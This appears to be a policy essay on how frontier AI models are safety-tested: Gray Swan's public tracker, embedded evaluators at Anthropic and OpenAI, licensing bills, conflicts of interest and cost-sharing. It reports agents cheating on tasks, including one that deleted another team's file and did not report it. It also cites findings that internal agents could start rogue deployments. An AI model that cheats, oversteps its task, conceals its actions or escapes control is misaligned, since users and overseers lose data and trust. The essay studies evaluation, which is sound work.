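In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker contains 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private and publishes every result.

Gray Swan ran a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

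| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, although the two worst models were closed. Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so knowing who developed a model is a poor substitute for testing it.

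Each model had at least 125 runs. With only 125, a score of 0.8 percent would mean a single case of cheating, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance, though the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent could not. A comparison like this is also easier to interpret than companies' own reports, because every model was tested on the same tasks with the same definition of cheating.

The marginal cost is probably low. At $1.84 a run, the average for agent benchmarks in 2025, running 125 attempts on each of 20 models would cost $4,600. Gray Swan's public contests also spread the cost of human attackers across many models. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes for attacks on 147 models, or roughly $7,000 a model, compared with $80,000 for one model for the expert red-teamers in the thorough budget. The prize figure excludes Gray Swan's staff and the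 model usage, and contestants may know less about viruses than the experts do.

A private tracker can test a small developer's model without the developer's consent if the model is publicly available, but it cannot easily test an unreleased one. The cheating benchmark does not measure whether a model can help with a weapon. Two others measure how well safeguards hold up against people seeking such help, and each covers 54 models. Gray Swan sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that many models are unsafe. Publishing the method and every score makes that interest less of a problem, but another body could not fully repeat the tests without the private questions.

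### Where evaluators work now

The most experienced outside evaluators spend much of their time at the largest laboratories. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work with access like that of employees. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI announced four "embedded assessors", whose staff will examine its models and safety work from inside the company: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for dangerous behaviour), Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models).

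| Evaluator and laboratory | Known size or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments intended | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
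| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not published | What happens inside models during training |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (copies running outside the company's control) but could not have made them very robust. All four companies are far above the revenue thresholds in the state laws.

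This work uses a lot of scarce labour. Six people working for four months is about 100 person-weeks, more than the evaluation staff time needed for four thorough tests. If METR's six people stay at Anthropic for a year, their time would be enough for about eleven such tests. Even so, moving them to small developers might not be worthwhile. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, competent evaluators have to work inside the laboratories with the strongest models. Covering small developers would then require more evaluators, or tests that less experienced people can run.

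Testers who work inside a company may still not see everything. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. METR's team has company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

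OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

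Small developers might find it easier to be open with evaluators, since they have fewer staff and systems to examine. But few could offer what attracts evaluators to large laboratories, such as the newest models, computing power and a chance to influence the most important decisions.

### Licensed and registered evaluators

Two American proposals would turn outside evaluation into a legal duty for large companies. Both let the developer choose and pay the evaluator.

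The FRONTIER Act would require only very large frontier developers, its highest tier, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". A new under secretary of commerce would issue the licences. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licence applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The organisation would then judge whether the developer's safety framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, a broader question than whether the developer followed its own framework.

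The developer must give the organisation unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The organisation sends each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

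Anthropic's draft bill would instead have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that laboratories could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators too would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft sets no licensing standards, and evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

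Bullock's worry is reasonable because a developer gains little from a stricter evaluator. Suppose one firm offers a careful assessment for $500,000 and another a superficial one for $50,000. If both satisfy the law, a developer that cares mainly about compliance will choose the cheaper one. A licensing requirement can exclude the superficial firm, but the careful firm then faces less competition and can charge more.

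Licensing could also leave too few evaluators. A team of four that needs six weeks for a thorough test can do about seven a year. Ten teams could therefore test 70 models a year, but if only three qualified for a licence, they could test 21. That may be enough for the handful of companies in the bill's highest tier, but not if lawmakers extended the same duty to hundreds of small developers, who would be bidding for evaluators' time against some of the richest companies in the world.

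The bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage of licensed organisations. The duty begins no earlier than a year after the under secretary licenses the first organisation with room for a client, so it never starts if none qualifies. Every very large developer may have to hire the same organisation if only one qualifies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of licensed organisations, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

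Two other provisions should attract more applicants. A licensed organisation may hire specialists for part of the work, so a small biology laboratory could take part without running a whole assessment, though it would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The bill also protects licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except those brought by victims over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This lowers the cost of insurance, but it also means an evaluator who was merely careless would pay no damages.

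Instead, an evaluator's incentive to test rigorously has to come from the threat of losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the evaluator verified fail to reach the required level of safety, unless the evaluator identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. An evaluator therefore has a strong reason to record every weakness it finds, but it may also have a reason to avoid risky clients.

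### The conflict of interest

Banning payment for good results does not remove the conflict of interest, because the evaluator may still want to be hired again. Refusing all payment does not fully remove it either. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its assessment, though OpenAI covers the computing and approves the staff. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unrestricted donations from OpenAI employees made up 6 percent of its 2025 revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent. It received nothing from the companies themselves. Whether Transluce could show its independence from the industry under the FRONTIER Act would depend on regulations that have not been written.

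*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar ties in the AI Evaluator Forum, where many of the twelve member research organisations share staff, board members and donors with the industry or with charities concerned about AI risk. A second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the forum's standard for evaluators. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. It also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will lose them access next time.

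These ties do not prove that any evaluation was biased, and some are hard to avoid. People who know how to test a frontier model have often worked with one, and few donors outside the field have paid for such work. Besides withholding access, though, a developer could buy an evaluator that its smaller rivals rely on. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, according to a press report that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire declined.

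Separating payment from the choice of evaluator should help more than disclosure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published a two-year experiment in 2013 that tested such a separation in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received a fixed fee from a central pool and had their readings rechecked. They were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much central payment alone reduced false reports. Pollution readings are also easier to check than judgements about an AI model.

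Large frontier developers already pay fees under the FRONTIER Act, but only enough to run the Act's register of companies. Congress could extend the fees to pay for assessments and let the under secretary assign the evaluators.

### Drug fees and chemical data

The US Food and Drug Administration offers a precedent for fees that depend on company size. In fiscal year 2025 it charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. It waives this fee for a company's first application if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees and no approved product on the market. The standard fee for a high-risk medical device was about $541,000. Companies with sales of up to $100 million paid a quarter of that, and those with sales of up to $30 million paid nothing for their first application.

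The discount changes who pays but not the standard of evidence, so a small company's drug still has to be safe and effective. This is a better model for AI than an exemption, which removes the test along with its cost. However, the device fee jumps when a company's sales pass $100 million. Its next application costs about $406,000 more, or 0.4 percent of its sales.

But the FDA's fee covers only the review. Applicants must still fund their own clinical trials, which usually cost far more. Similarly, a small AI developer that got a discount on the review of its safety report would still have to pay for the elicitation, the biologists and any laboratory trial.

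Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, companies share the cost of tests. Companies that make or import the same substance must normally register it together. A company that registers later must not repeat an animal test that another company has already done, and instead pays the owner of the results a share of the cost. If the companies can't agree on how to divide the cost, they split it equally. By the last major registration deadline in 2018, companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances, or about four for each substance.

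Small companies complained that the firms leading these groups charged high prices without explaining them. In 2016 the European Commission required the groups to itemise their costs and to charge each company only for the data it needs. Fee rules adopted in 2013 had already cut the official registration fee by 35 percent for medium-sized companies, 65 percent for small ones and 95 percent for the smallest.

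Data sharing works for chemicals because benzene from one factory is much the same as benzene from another. AI models from different laboratories vary much more, so testing one reveals little about another. Fine-tuned versions of the same model are much more alike. If 675 companies modified one model and split the $231,000 cost of testing the original, each would pay about $342. Retesting its own version for $500 would bring each company's total to about $842. A law could require the original developer to share its results at cost, as REACH does for animal tests.

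### Forty developers and one programme

Suppose 40 developers each have one model that needs a thorough test. They set up a joint programme that writes one new set of biology questions for $400,000, runs one laboratory trial for $1.9 million and tests every model for $231,000.

> Common costs: $400,000 + $1,900,000 = $2.3 million
>
> Tests of individual models: 40 × $231,000 = $9.24 million
>
> Total: $11.54 million

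If each developer paid for everything itself, it would spend about $2.53 million, and the 40 together would spend $101 million. One trial could not include 40 models, so the programme would include only the few strongest and use cheaper tests to compare the others with them.

Four of the developers have annual revenue of $30 billion each, six have $1 billion, ten have $100 million and twenty have $10 million, for a total of $127.2 billion. The programme could split its bill equally or in proportion to revenue. It could also charge each developer for its own model's test and split only the common costs in proportion to revenue.

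| Revenue of each developer | Number | Testing alone | Equal split | Split by revenue | Own test plus share of common costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 4 | $2.53 million | $288,500 | $2.72 million | $773,000 |
| $1 billion | 6 | $2.53 million | $288,500 | $90,700 | $249,000 |
| $100 million | 10 | $2.53 million | $288,500 | $9,070 | $232,800 |
| $10 million | 20 | $2.53 million | $288,500 | $907 | $231,200 |

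If developers split the cost of testing equally, the smallest pay 2.9 percent of their revenue and the largest pay 0.001 percent. If they split it in proportion to revenue, each pays about 0.009 percent, so a firm with $10 million in revenue would pay about $900 for a thorough test.

The four largest developers would then pay 94 percent of the total. Each would pay about $190,000 more than testing alone would cost, so it would have a reason to leave a voluntary programme. If all four left, the total would fall only to $10.6 million, because the common costs would stay the same. The payment from each of the smallest developers would rise to $14,700, which is still 0.15 percent of its revenue. The six developers with $1 billion each in revenue would then pay the most, at $1.47 million each.

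Charging each developer for its own test would keep the largest developers in the programme, since they would pay less than a third of what it costs them to test on their own. But the smallest would save almost nothing beyond the common costs, and their $231,200 charge would be 2.3 percent of their revenue. A small firm that isn't legally required to test would probably not join. A voluntary programme therefore risks losing either the large companies that have the money or the small ones that need help. A compulsory fee avoids this, and it would be small enough that it would hardly burden even the largest companies.

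### Competition and dependence

Sharing the cost of testing should make it easier for small firms to compete. It removes most of the fixed cost, and a result from a respected body could help them win cautious customers. But a small firm could come to rely on its rivals for test results it needs to sell its product.

Who controls the programme matters more here than who funds it. If contributions determined votes, four companies would run the programme in the example. They could choose tests that suited their own models, or put their own releases first in the queue. A month's wait matters far more to a startup with one product than to a company with several. Small developers would also have to hand unreleased models to a body that their competitors fund, and its staff might later go to work for those competitors.

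A public body could reduce these risks by collecting the fee as a levy, owning the test questions and assigning the evaluators. It could handle models in order of danger and date of submission, and bar its staff from joining a contributor for a year or two after they leave. Small developers would depend on the government instead. That dependence has its own risks, as the American centre's changes show, but a government does not normally sell a competing model. A levy fixed in law would also be harder to cut than an annual appropriation.

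Companies that fine-tune other people's models would still need the original developer's test results as a baseline, and that developer may sell a competing product. It could withhold the results, charge too much for them or release them late. Requiring it to share them at an itemised cost would address the first two problems, and a deadline would address the third. An original developer that never tested its model would have nothing to share, so the programme would have to test popular open-weight models itself.
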